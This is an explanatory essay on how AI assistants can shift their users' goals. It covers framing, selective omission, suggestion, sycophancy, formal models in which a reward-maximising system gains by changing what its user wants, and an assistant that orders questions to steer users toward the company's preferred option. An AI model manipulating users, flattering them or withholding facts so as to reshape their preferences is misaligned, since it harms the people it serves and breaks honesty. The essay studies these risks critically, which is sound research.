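# How AI systems can change the goals of the people who direct them

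## The person who supplies the goals, and four ways an AI might change them

A large language model is a program that learns to predict how a text continues by training on very large amounts of text. Companies build assistants such as ChatGPT on these models, and people use the assistants to write, analyse data, plan and think through decisions about their lives. In most of this work, the person chooses the goals and the assistant contributes knowledge, speed and skill.

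Some AI safety researchers see that division of labour as a safeguard. Much of the worry about advanced AI concerns autonomous agents, which have goals of their own and choose actions to reach them with little human help. A model without lasting goals has nothing of its own to pursue against people's wishes. If a person supplies the goals and the persistence to follow them through, the two can work as one capable unit, a human-AI composite, whose aims are the person's. But an assistant without goals can still change its user's goals through what it mentions, proposes and praises. If it does, the safeguard is weaker than it looks, even though the person is still formally in charge.

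### Cyborgism and the question of who steers

Nicholas Kees and janus built a research programme on this pairing in *Cyborgism* (2023), a long post on how to speed up AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The programme uses base models, which have learned only to predict text and have not been further trained as chat assistants. They argued that the GPT models of the time lacked several things an agent needs, since the models did not keep to a goal, lost track of long documents, had little contact with the real world and behaved erratically. Other developers treated these as faults to fix, but Kees and janus thought the fixes dangerous because they would give the models what they lacked to be autonomous agents. They proposed that a person provide what was missing instead. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to the same programme, assigns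 agency, planning and goal-formation to the human.

Their standard example of a suitable tool was Loom, a writing interface that displays a model's output as a branching tree. The model produces several continuations from any point in a text. The person reads them, keeps one, discards the rest and asks for more from there, or goes back to an earlier fork. These choices shape the text to the person's own purposes, and according to the post, "the human is the only one steering" in such a composite.

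Janus's own account of the method is more mixed. Janus could take a text anywhere without writing a word of it, by choosing among up to a dozen continuations at a time. But janus could fix only so many features of the text at once, and had neither chosen nor foreseen the story in which one especially useful passage appeared. One choice among twelve carries at most about 3.6 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of 12), and ten such choices in a row select one path from about 62 billion, which gives the person a lot of control. But the model writes every continuation, each of which may be as long as a paragraph, so a person who only selects continuations is limited to what the model offers.

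One reader who welcomed the post's proposal wrote that "The human is doing the steering" is false when "stated unconditionally", because some steering also happens within the text the model writes. Another objected that nobody knows how to tell whether a person keeps control of the cyborg they become part of. Someone defending the proposal replied that the whole point is to make systems "where the human remains fully in control", and that learning to tell is critical to doing so. This reply describes what the designers want, which is no evidence about what happens to the goals of people who use the tool. *Cyborgism* itself concedes a significant risk of building systems in which the human is not the source of agency.

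The objection applies more strongly to ordinary chat assistants than to Loom. Kees and janus wrote that further training makes a model more goal-directed, and that afterwards "everything becomes filtered through the preferences and biases of that process". They warned that an AI's preferences could then enter a person's thinking and steer it from the background. Users of chat assistants face this risk, and they usually see one answer where a Loom user sees several.

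Other writers doubt that the person can supply the goals while the AI supplies only the skill. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, also treat person and AI as one cognitive unit and leave goal-setting to the person. But they argue that the AI shapes attention and frames choices before conscious deliberation starts, and that users absorb AI-generated preferences into their self-image. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that AI systems help shape what people attend to, value and come to want. These arguments concern what can happen, and experiments and records are needed to establish how often it happens and how far it goes.

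### From a belief to an overall goal

Someone who says an AI assistant changed her mind may mean several things. Suppose a chemistry teacher wants to leave teaching and spends a few months planning the move with an assistant.

| What might change | What it is | In the teacher's case |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Something she takes to be true | Laboratories in her town are short of managers |
| Attitude | A favourable or unfavourable view of something | She dislikes the thought of working in sales |
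| Preference | A ranking of some options over others, which may or may not reflect a lasting goal | She would rather retrain part-time than take a year out |
| Requirement | The smallest checkable condition that a result should meet | The course must cost less than £3,000 |
| Sub-goal | An outcome she aims at as part of the main aim | A certificate in laboratory management by next summer |
| Overall goal | The main outcome she aims at | A job that leaves her evenings free for her children |

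A person's lower-level goals can be defined precisely. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, write a goal as a pair *g* = (*o*, *R*), where *o* is the desired outcome and *R* is the set of requirements it should satisfy. The teacher's certificate is an outcome, and "under £3,000" and "taught at weekends" are two of its requirements. An overall goal divides into sub-goals, and both connect to requirements. Using this form, an observer with a transcript can trace each requirement to the message in which it first appears, which is seldom possible for something as broad as wanting a different life.

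Goals at these levels can change separately. If the teacher learns that laboratories hire people without the certificate, she will drop that sub-goal because she doesn't need it for her overall goal, which hasn't changed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and notes that a person can lose control at a low level while keeping it at a higher one.

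Their framework also allows for losses that spread upward, which could happen unnoticed in planning. Suppose the teacher's plan acquires, one reasonable step at a time, a minimum salary, a management title and a shortlist of three firms. These are only requirements, but together they may rule out every job that ends at five o'clock. The teacher would still name free evenings as her aim, but the plan would serve a different one. Researchers would see this large change if they read the plan, but not if they only surveyed her about what she wants.

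### Framing, selective information, suggestion and sycophancy

Framing means presenting the same options or facts in a way that makes some considerations stand out. For example, the laboratory job in the teacher's town pays £4,000 less than she earns now and ends at five each day, and an assistant can mention either the hours or the pay cut first. Framing most directly affects attitudes and preferences. But if the assistant puts pay first in every comparison for three months, she may come to judge the whole move by pay.

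Selective information changes which facts the user is given. It consists of true or false material chosen so that one conclusion looks better supported. When the teacher asks how former teachers fare in software, the assistant might describe five who doubled their salaries and leave out those who were back in a classroom within a year. Every sentence could be accurate. She comes to believe that the move usually succeeds, and she adopts learning to program as a new sub-goal of an overall goal she has not changed. This can happen without anyone intending it. "Chosen" here covers any process in the model that determines what an answer contains, and none of these routes requires the model to have a plan for the user.

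A suggestion is an option, next step or wording that the AI offers and the person may take up. For example, the assistant ends an answer by asking whether the teacher would like a comparison of salaries for product managers in biotechnology. She had never considered that job, but she says yes, and a week later it is on her list. Unlike selective information, a suggestion can add a requirement or sub-goal without first changing what the person believes about the world.

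Kim and colleagues distinguish direct influence, in which one party writes or modifies a requirement, from indirect influence, in which one party's action leads the other to write it. An assistant influences a user indirectly when it offers options for the user to pick from, or when it produces a draft that prompts the user to ask for something new. This influence is easy to miss afterwards because the decisive words are the user's. Their example is a student who types every word of an essay whose central thesis came from the model. In the conversation logs they studied, models contributed more to specific requirements than to overall goals, and users are perhaps least likely to notice influence on specific requirements.

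Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) divides it into informational, cognitive and affective kinds, according to whether the model endorses a factual claim, an evaluation or a feeling. After a bad afternoon at school, the teacher might write that parents will pay anything for a chemistry tutor, that she should resign on Monday and start a tutoring company, and that she is right to be furious with her head teacher. A sycophantic assistant would show all three kinds by agreeing with her claim about parents, praising her plan and endorsing her anger.

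Sycophancy can change a user's goals even though it pushes them toward what they already think. The tutoring company was a thought on a bad afternoon, and praise can help turn a passing preference into a settled aim. Agreement also removes an objection that might have made her reconsider. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) describes how a model's manner may give an impression of agreement while the content of its replies advances positions that challenge the user's beliefs, so that the user does not recognise the influence. For example, the assistant might warmly approve of free evenings and, in the same reply, fill the plan with steps toward a start-up that would consume them.

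### What the drift claim needs

A person's goals could change by all of these routes without the composite coming to pursue what the model favours. That stronger claim is about drift, a lasting movement of a composite's goals toward the model's tendencies. A model's tendencies are the options, values and styles that it favours across many users when nobody tells it which to favour. The claim needs four conditions:

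- the exchange changes what the person aims at;
- the change goes toward the model's tendencies;
- the change lasts, and further changes add to it;
- the person's own corrections do not outweigh it.

People planning a career change often revise their goals without any help from AI. A teacher who settles on biotechnology after six months with an AI assistant might have made the same choice after six months with a careers adviser, so showing that the assistant changed her goals requires some comparison with what would have happened without it. The assistant must also have changed a goal, and not only a belief about something like salaries. A change of goal is not always a loss, so whether it was wrong is a separate question from whether it happened. Chin and colleagues observe that AI can disrupt goal-setting but can also widen the range of goals a person is able to set, by raising options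 that would not otherwise have been apparent.

To tell whether a user's goals have drifted toward the model's tendencies, a researcher has to know those tendencies independently of the user. They could ask the model the teacher's question in hundreds of versions, without stating any preference, and note which answers recur. If self-employment recurs and drift is occurring, users with quite different starting points should move toward self-employment. Goals may well change in some other direction. One reader of *Cyborgism* expected that if a composite of human and AI went wrong, it would show an emergent goal structure not really present in either part. Sycophancy could even move two users further apart by reinforcing each one's first thoughts.

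Whether changes to a person's goals add up depends heavily on whether they get corrected. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) gives a theoretical account of how sycophancy may accumulate over long use. But the teacher may have second thoughts after she sleeps on the plan, talks to her partner, asks a different assistant, or rereads what she wrote in the first week.

A made-up example shows how much her second thoughts matter. Suppose each week of conversation moves her aims a tenth of the remaining way toward what the model favours. Without second thoughts, her aims cover about 65 per cent of the distance in ten weeks. If second thoughts also pull her back each week by a tenth of the distance she has moved, her aims settle halfway. If that pull is four times as strong, they settle a fifth of the way along. The same weekly push can therefore have a large or small effect,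 and researchers cannot tell which from an experiment that lasts one session. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* proposes studying people who use several systems, to see whether comparing them slows drift or whether users gradually come to rely on one.

No one kind of study can test all of this. Formal models can show when a system would gain from changing what its user wants, but they have to assume how people respond. Studies of recommender systems, the programs that pick which posts or videos a person sees, can observe behaviour over long periods, but clicks are uncertain evidence of a person's goals. Randomised trials provide the best evidence that an exchange caused a change, because they compare people who had the exchange with people who did not. However, a trial that measures attitudes after an hour provides no evidence about overall goals or about attitudes a month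 later. Conversation records can show who introduced a requirement, but not what that person would have done alone. A case report can follow one person through a lasting change, but it cannot establish how common such changes are or what else caused them.

The direction of change may be easiest to see across many people at once. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) distinguishes modeling one user's changing preferences from its own subject, how AI alignment plays out across a whole population. The two require different data. If people who use the same model grow more alike in what they write or choose, they may be moving toward its tendencies. That similarity alone would not show which route led them there, or whether anyone's overall goal had changed.

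## Formal models of an AI that can change what its user wants

Formal models of influence usually start from the Markov decision process, a mathematical description of an agent that makes a series of choices. It has a set of possible world states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function assigning a number to each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. In a music service, for example, the state might be what a listener has heard so far, the action is the next song, and the reward might be 1 whenever she listens to the end.

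The reward function in such a process never changes, so a developer who trains a system this way assumes that the user wants the same things at the end as at the start. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They defined a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, as a tuple of five parts:

*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R_θ*⟩

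- *S* is the set of states of the world outside the person.
- Θ (capital theta) is the set of states that the person's mind can be in, so far as they affect how she evaluates things. A single one of these states is θ.
- *A* is the set of actions open to the AI.
- *T* is the transition rule. Given the present world, the present θ and the AI's action, it gives the probability of each combination of next world and next θ.
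- *R_θ* is a family of reward functions, one for each θ. It gives the value that a person in state θ puts on a step.

An AI's action can change the person who evaluates its next action, and that person can score the same action differently before and after the change.

θ covers much more than goals. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs and emotions in it, because the methods that learn a reward function from people's feedback cannot cleanly separate these from preferences. When the chemistry teacher drops the certificate that she turns out not to need, a DR-MDP may record a new θ although her overall goal is the same. Results from this model are about changes in how a person evaluates what an AI does, which may or may not be changes in what she ultimately wants.

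### When changing the user pays

Suppose the music service has ten steps with one listener. Playing what she likes now earns 1 per step. The service can instead use one step, which earns 0, to play music that changes her taste, and every later step then earns 2. If it never changes her taste, it earns 10. If it does so in the first step, it earns 0 + 9 × 2 = 18. Over *H* steps, changing her taste at the start earns 2(*H* − 1) and never changing it earns *H*, so changing it earns more whenever there are more than two steps. Each step of delay lowers the total by 1, so the best policy changes her taste immediately.

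Nobody has to instruct the service to do this. Her taste affects future reward, so a policy that maximises reward will make use of it. This is an influence incentive. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences a person if it changes the probabilities of the mental states she passes through, compared with an inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing. An incentive exists if every best policy influences her. In the music example, there is an incentive at three steps or more. With exactly two steps, both plans earn 2, so one of the best policies does not influence her and there is no incentive.

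Inaction, which is easy to define in a toy example, is hard to define for a chat assistant. Tappin (2026) argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that the harm from people adopting sycophantic AI depends on what the AI replaces. Influence also depends on the alternative, since the teacher's plans would have developed differently with a careers adviser than with nobody to talk to. Carroll and colleagues accept that the baseline is hard to define in practice and advise more caution about influence where defining it is hardest.

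One remedy is to train the service to maximise only the next step's reward. In the music example this removes the incentive, because changing the listener's taste earns 0 now and leaving it alone earns 1. But it does not prevent accidental influence. If some song earns 1.1 now and happens to dull her liking for everything else, a one-step system will play it for the extra 0.1 and change her taste anyway. Similarly, in the paper's clickbait example, misleading headlines earn more at once, but readers then trust the recommendations less. Carroll and colleagues count this as an influence incentive too, since the best one-step policy changes the reader. Earlier definitions were narrower and required the gain to result from the change itself.

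With a longer horizon, a system can influence its user in more ways and has more time to gain reward from doing so. Carroll and colleagues proved a general result for cases where the user has two possible mental states and the change from one to the other cannot be undone. If the average long-run reward after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the system has an incentive to cause the change whenever the horizon is long enough. This is because the system loses reward for making the change only once, while the gain recurs at every later step.

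However, a long horizon can also include losses that a short one leaves out. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone gives a reward of 1 per step. Influencing the person gives −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on downwards. Influence is the best policy for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. Over shorter horizons, the later rewards don't make up for the initial loss, and over longer ones, the falling rewards cancel the gain. A designer therefore cannot rule out influence just by choosing a short horizon or a long one.

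### Whose judgement counts

The total of 18 in the music example adds scores based on the listener's original taste to scores based on her changed taste. Suppose the new music scores 0 by her original taste. By that taste, the plan that changes her earns 0 over the ten steps and the plan that leaves her alone earns 10. If the old music scores 0 by her new taste, then by that taste the plan that changes her earns 18 and the plan that leaves her alone earns 0. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have.

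Two of their examples suggest that more careful mathematics will not remove the ambiguity. In one, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. He scores the exposure at −100 beforehand and at 100 once he believes the theories. If the AI adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, converting him gives a higher total than leaving him alone for any horizon longer than two steps. In the other, Diana is tired and lying on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while she is tired but is glad of it once she has energy. Many people would want the AI to leave Bob alone, and at least some would want it to nudge Diana. But the two problems have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards. A rule based only on those features must treat Bob and Diana alike, so treating them differently requires information from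 outside the model.

Even if Bob really values his later life at 100 a step, adding up the scores shows that converting him is better only if scores from different versions of a person are on one scale. Carroll and colleagues give a case that makes this assumption look doubtful. A person in her usual state scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In the influenced state, she scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction by the same margin. Yet over ten steps inaction scores 50, while influencing her in every step but the last scores 185, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything. Maximising the total therefore means influencing her, even though she prefers inaction in both states.

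The early Bob could in principle protect himself by scoring his conversion so low that no later gain could outweigh it. But the later Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop adjusting them.

### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues proved that a DR-MDP can always be converted into an ordinary decision problem once a designer decides whose scores to count. That decision is the hard part, and they compared eight ways of making it, each a notion of what it would mean for an AI to be aligned with a person who changes.

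| Notion | Who judges each step | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at that step | The AI can gain by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person as she is at the start | The AI may hold her to views she would have outgrown |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | The AI cannot help her develop beyond that, and may still influence her |
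| Constrained real-time reward | The person as she is at that step, with any influence forbidden | Inaction is often the only option left |
| Myopic reward | The person as she is now, for one step only | Influence that pays at once remains, and the AI is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designer selects | The designer has to select it, and serving it can still change her |
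| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Inaction is often the only option left |

The last notion requires a policy to be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person rates it at least as highly as inaction. The policy must also be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other unambiguously desirable policy is better for some version of the person and worse for none.

In the music example, real-time and final reward both favour changing the listener's taste. Privileged reward favours whatever the selected version of her prefers. If inaction means playing what she already likes, the other five leave her taste alone, but three of them fail in another of the paper's examples, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and he does nothing about it. An AI could motivate him, but once he is a poet he hates it and scores every further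 step at −10. Under initial, natural shifts and myopic reward, the AI does best by pushing him into poetry and continuing to push, because the man who had the ambition would have approved.

Maximising initial reward can also lock users into preferences they would otherwise drop. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, and he later drops the theories, the best policy is to win him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Periodic retraining may not help, because a locked-in user will ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also describe a two-player cooking game in which the human partner comes to enjoy whichever task she does more of. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block her from the plates until she worked with the onions instead, because onions bring in more reward. A robot that maximises initial reward would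 keep her away from the onions in case she came to like them.

The remaining two notions, constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD, avoid unwanted influence by permitting very little. Constrained real-time reward never allows the AI trainer to nudge Diana, because the nudge makes her develop differently than she would have without it. ParetoUD never allows it either, because her tired self objects. ParetoUD does allow some influence. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. All the possible Taylors agree that staying stuck is worst, so the AI may encourage either career. Such agreement was rare in the examples, and in most of them the AI should do nothing under these two notions.

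The paper concludes that all eight notions either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Its evidence is a set of small constructed examples, which prove that each notion can fail but do not show how often it would fail with real people. Some other notion might also do better than these eight. In the model, people cannot directly score a change in their own preferences, so it captures meta-preferences only indirectly. If Diana could say that she welcomes nudges and Bob could say that he does not welcome conversion, the two cases would no longer be identical. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. *Constructive Alignment* concludes more generally that alignment is underdetermined until someone specifies which of a person's evolving preferences should count.

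### Steering by the choice of questions

An assistant can also affect what a person ends up with without changing her tastes. In *Controlling the Conversation*, Banchio, Liu and Perlroth (2026) modelled an assistant that can only choose which questions to ask and in what order. Each of *n* items has one value to the company behind the assistant and another to the user. The company knows only its own values, and the user learns hers only through the conversation. Each question divides the remaining items into groups, such as by asking whether she wants somewhere casual or somewhere smart. She senses each group's average value to her and picks the group with the highest, which the assistant then divides further. The conversation ends when she picks a group containing a single item.

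Suppose there are three restaurants. The company earns 10 if the user goes to the steakhouse, 5 for the bistro and 1 for the noodle bar. To her they are worth 0, 5 and 9. If the assistant asks whether she would like the bistro or something else, "something else" is worth 4.5 to her on average, so she chooses the bistro. She never finds out that she would have liked the noodle bar much more. Banchio and colleagues also proved that a user in this model never regrets an earlier answer given what she learns from later questions, so the steering would be hard for her to notice.

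Her own values still limit what the assistant can achieve. Each group she picks has an average value at least as high as that of the set it came from, so the item she ends with is worth at least the average of all the items, which is about 4.7 here. No series of questions can send her to the steakhouse, which would earn the company the most but is worth 0 to her.

The company's other difficulty is that it doesn't know how much she values each restaurant. If the assistant always opens with the steakhouse, she declines, compares the two remaining restaurants and picks the noodle bar. The company earns 1 when a better opening would have earned it 5. Always opening with the bistro does no better overall, because a second user, who values the three at 5, 0 and 9, would have accepted the steakhouse if offered it first. Offered the bistro first, she too ends up at the noodle bar, and the company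 earns 1 when it could have earned 10. Any fixed plan of questions does badly with some user, and if the restaurants differ enough in value to the company, it can earn only a tiny fraction of what was possible.

Randomising protects the company against this. If the assistant opens with the steakhouse about 53 per cent of the time and with the bistro about 47 per cent, then whatever the user's values are, the company can expect at least 58 per cent of what it could have earned by knowing them in advance. The best fixed plan guarantees only 20 per cent. For *n* items in general, Banchio and colleagues proved that the best random policy guarantees at least 1/(*n* − 1) of that maximum, which is one ninth for ten items. They also showed that the assistant can achieve the best guarantee without elaborate questions, by proposing one item at a time against "something else".

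In an article for Bocconi University, Banchio compares a fixed plan to a waiter who always recommends the most expensive dish first. He argues that the result bears on calls for full algorithmic transparency, because a fully predictable algorithm is fragile. In the model, though, randomising protects the company's earnings. When the company's interests conflict with the user's, as in the noodle bar example, the user has no reason to want the assistant's steering to be more robust.

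The assistant's power also depends on whether the user can leave and on what she knows about the items it leaves out. If she has an alternative elsewhere that the company can't observe, the assistant does best to offer more variety, and every item has some chance of appearing. If she can sense the average value of the hidden items and will leave when that average beats everything on offer, the assistant never gains by hiding items. But if she knows nothing about the hidden items and stays regardless, the assistant does best to show her only the item that the company likes most, so she goes to the steakhouse. This last case is an extreme form of selective information, and the only one of the three in which her own values don't protect her.

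After such a conversation, the user still wants a good dinner, and the AI has steered only her choice of restaurant. Such steering could matter more in a longer project, because an option she accepts may become a sub-goal.

### Whether present assistants fit the assumptions

The music example assumes that the system optimises over many steps and that tastes are easy to change. The standard method for training assistants, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does not meet the first assumption. People compare a model's responses, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. Carroll and colleagues described the standard version in 2024 as optimising only the next response, ignoring how the conversation went afterwards. Such training gives an assistant no incentive to accept a poor rating today in return for a more easily pleased user next month.

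This is less reassuring than it sounds, because people rate a response after reading it, so the response can influence its own rating. That influence matters for models trained on user approval, and it can occur even when a model looks no further ahead than a single reply.

Short-horizon training can also have long-horizon effects. Suppose a company selects each reply by predicting how long the user will keep her subscription, and regularly retrains the predictor on what users did. Although the assistant considers only one reply at a time, Carroll and colleagues showed that repeating this cycle is equivalent to a standard method for finding the best long-horizon policy, provided the predictions are accurate enough. In practice, the predictions may well not be that accurate. To know whether an assistant has an incentive to change what its user wants, one would have to know what its developer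 measures and over what period. Long tasks alone do not create this incentive, because an assistant that works for hours on software gains nothing by changing its user's tastes unless its reward depends on her later reactions.

The second assumption is about people, but the formal work includes no measurements of them. The music example makes tastes very easy to change: one step at a reward of 0 permanently raises the reward from 1 to 2 per step. If the new taste earned only 1.1 per step, changing it would raise the total reward only over more than 11 steps. If the change also took five steps at 0, that would rise to more than 55 steps. If the new taste earned 2 but the listener returned to her old taste after one step, the change would never raise the total, because 0 followed by 2 equals 1 followed by 1.

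Overall goals are probably harder to change than specific requirements. One suggestion may be enough to alter a requirement such as a price limit. Changing the teacher's wish for free evenings with her children would presumably take far more, and she would have many chances to return to it. Kim and colleagues found that AI models contributed more to specific requirements than to overall goals, which fits this guess but does not measure how hard either is to change. The assumption that goals are easy to change is therefore plausible for the details of a task, but the formal models offer no support for applying it to overall goals.

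An assistant can steer a user through questions without either assumption, as long as it chooses the questions to serve some aim other than the user's and the user relies on it to learn what the options are. Banchio and colleagues present their model as a theoretical exercise and don't claim that its policies are practical. Their user is also unusually passive, since she can only pick from the groups the assistant offers. Someone using a real chat assistant can ignore the question about the bistro and ask where to find good noodles.

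## When a change of goals is help and when it is interference

The diner who asks for noodles already knows that she likes them, but someone planning something unfamiliar often has no preference yet, and an assistant can hardly help her without affecting what she wants. When the chemistry teacher first asks about leaving teaching, she has never considered whether she would like to manage a laboratory, so she has no view yet. If the assistant explains what laboratory managers do, she will form one, and her list of jobs may change. An assistant that avoided affecting her goals at all would have to withhold that explanation.

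### Preferences that people form while choosing

People often work out a preference only when someone asks for it. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971) ran three experiments in which participants chose between two bets, one with a higher chance of winning and one with a larger prize, and later priced each bet separately. Participants who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other. For example, someone might choose a nine-in-ten chance of £4 over a one-in-five chance of £18, then put a higher price on the second bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downward, so the size of the prize affects prices more than choices.

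An assistant may get one ranking of two jobs if it asks a teacher to choose between them, and the opposite ranking if it asks what salary would make each job acceptable. Neither ranking is obviously the teacher's true preference. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) asked in what sense preferences exist if equivalent ways of asking put the options in different orders.

Not every goal is a product of the conversation. *Constructive Alignment* cites research in which choosing an option made people value it more, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. It also distinguishes short-term wants from practical goals, identity and fairly stable values. The way an assistant phrases its questions could therefore easily affect how the teacher ranks two jobs she has never done, but it probably wouldn't affect her wish for free evenings.

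The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff argued in 1991 that reflection helps people turn general values into concrete preferences. Blair, Larson and Law built a system on this idea in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). Participants commented on examples of a simulated agent's behaviour. A language model then guessed which features they were judging by and suggested others, and participants explained which of these mattered to them. In two studies with 30 participants in all, a model that used this dialogue predicted their later judgements 9 to 12 per cent more accurately than one without the reflective part. The dialogue may have brought out what participants already valued, but because they made those judgements after it, the language model may also have given them criteria that they then applied.

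### The argument for agents that teach

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that AI agents should help users construct preferences, not just ask about them. Someone buying hiking boots who has never heard of lug depth, the depth of the tread on the sole, cannot say what depth she wants. An agent can learn her budget by asking. For other features, she needs to see examples first, and for technical ones, such as the choice between viscose and lyocell fabric, she needs an explanation.

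The researchers tested this idea on 25 people in a simulated search for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help at least once. Participants went on to state a preference 85 per cent of the time after asking for examples and 75 per cent of the time after asking for an explanation.

Saracay and colleagues also built a benchmark of simulated shoppers who form a preference only when an agent gives the right kind of help. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item in 94.3 per cent of cases when it had the shopper's full preferences from the start, but when the shopper had to form them in a conversation of up to five turns, the two found it in only 27.6 per cent. None of the five models tested brought out more than 54 per cent of a shopper's preferences, and none gave technical explanations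 unprompted. Replacing one model's item descriptions with complete ones raised the share of preferences it brought out from 44 to 61 per cent, and its success rate from 36 to 46 per cent.

These results support the claim that shoppers need information before they can say what they want, but they don't show that an agent's help leads people to the right preferences. In the sweater study, any preference that a participant wrote down counted as a success, even if the examples had created it. The simulated shoppers cannot be misled about what they want, because each has a target item that a real customer bought or rated highly, and forms preferences that match it whatever the agent explains. If people construct their preferences, there may be no such target, and the agent's choice of examples may help determine what they want.

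### Two ways to talk someone out of a plan

Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* that AI systems should not change people's values illegitimately or prevent legitimate changes. Whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about, not on whether the new value is good. Two conversations with the same outcome show how hard it is to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

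Suppose the teacher wants to resign and put £20,000 of savings into a tutoring company. In this invented example, 60 of every 100 similar companies fail within three years and 20 pay their founders twice a teacher's salary. In one conversation, the assistant gives her both figures and argues against the plan. In another, it leaves out the 20 successes. Everything it tells her is true in both conversations, and she drops the plan each time.

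| Test | With both figures | With the favourable figure left out |
|---|---|---|
| Her meta-preferences permit the change | Acceptable if she is willing to have an assistant argue with her plans | Unacceptable, unless she asked it to keep success stories from her |
| She would endorse the change on reflection | Acceptable if she is later glad | Acceptable if she is later glad, perhaps even after learning of the omission |
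| The change came through reasons | Acceptable | Acceptable if it is enough that she reasoned; unacceptable if the reasons she heard must be a fair selection |
| She knew of the influence and could resist it | Acceptable if the assistant's aim was plain | Unacceptable, unless the assistant told her it was giving one side |

### What she permits and what she later approves

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that only a user's meta-preferences, or preferences about her own preferences, can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a change of taste that someone else might resent. People also have preferences about what should be allowed to change them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict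 how a recommendation would change a user and ask her first, as film classifications warn viewers about content.

By this test, the conversation with the omission is not always the worse of the two. If the teacher knows that success stories carry her away, she might ask the assistant not to mention any. If she wants help writing the plan and has said that she does not want opinions, she has not permitted an argument against it, however accurate. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users. Some wanted to make their own decisions, and others worried about bias. The figure comes from coding respondents' written answers, so the other 82 per cent did not necessarily welcome such influence.

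Ashton and Franklin concede that a system could change a user's meta-preferences first and then change her preferences with her permission. They say that meta-preferences are more stable than preferences, but that nobody knows how easily a system could change them. The assistant could ask the teacher at the start of the project and keep to her answer, but this gives her earlier self authority over her later self, a problem that also arises in the formal models. Asking in advance also requires the assistant to predict how its answers will change her, which is much harder than rating a film for violence.

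Judging a change of goals by whether the person later approves of it requires no prediction. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) defends this test for nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. The test works well when the person already has the goal. For example, a forgetful heart patient who wants to take his medicine is glad when his doctor sends reminders.

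But the influence may itself have caused the person's approval. In one of Sunstein's examples, an insurer automatically enrols Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she prefers it. If the insurer had enrolled her in an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have preferred that one. Because she would approve of either plan, her approval is no evidence that the insurer chose the right one. Sunstein also cites the end of Orwell's *1984*, where a broken man loves Big Brother. *Constructive Alignment* is open to the same objection, because its version of the test uses the person's final preferences to judge the whole course of events.

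Sunstein replies that the test still rules some things out. If a cafeteria steers a worker toward salads and she dislikes them, the nudge fails the test. Where several outcomes would pass, he would examine people's welfare directly or see what informed people choose when they choose actively. This is a good reply when influence is weak. But the test rules out less as a system becomes able to change people more thoroughly, because they will reject fewer outcomes afterwards.

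Another reply is to ask the person again once she knows how the change came about. The assistant could show the teacher the missing figure. If a one-in-five chance of doubling her salary would have persuaded her to go ahead, she will probably object, and the test will have caught the omission. But in the first conversation she dropped the plan even with both figures. She may therefore be glad she kept her job and still resent the omission, because she can endorse a goal without endorsing how she came to it. Some researchers include the person's own sense of her values in the test. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for example, counts a changed view as genuine learning if the user has thought it through and feels that it authentically represents her values.

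Full information may not settle the matter either. Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that after some life-changing choices, people might be happy whichever option they took, so their own judgement doesn't identify a single right answer. Leaving a profession could be such a choice. Later regret is therefore stronger evidence against an influence than later approval is for it.

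### Reasons, openness and the power to resist

Another approach is to judge the influence by how it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) describes a family of theories on which manipulation bypasses or undermines reason. The conversation with the omission does not bypass the teacher's reasoning, since the omission works only because she reasons well from the failure rate. The philosopher Moti Gorin's account fits better. On his view, manipulation deliberately fails to track reasons but may leave the person's rationality intact.

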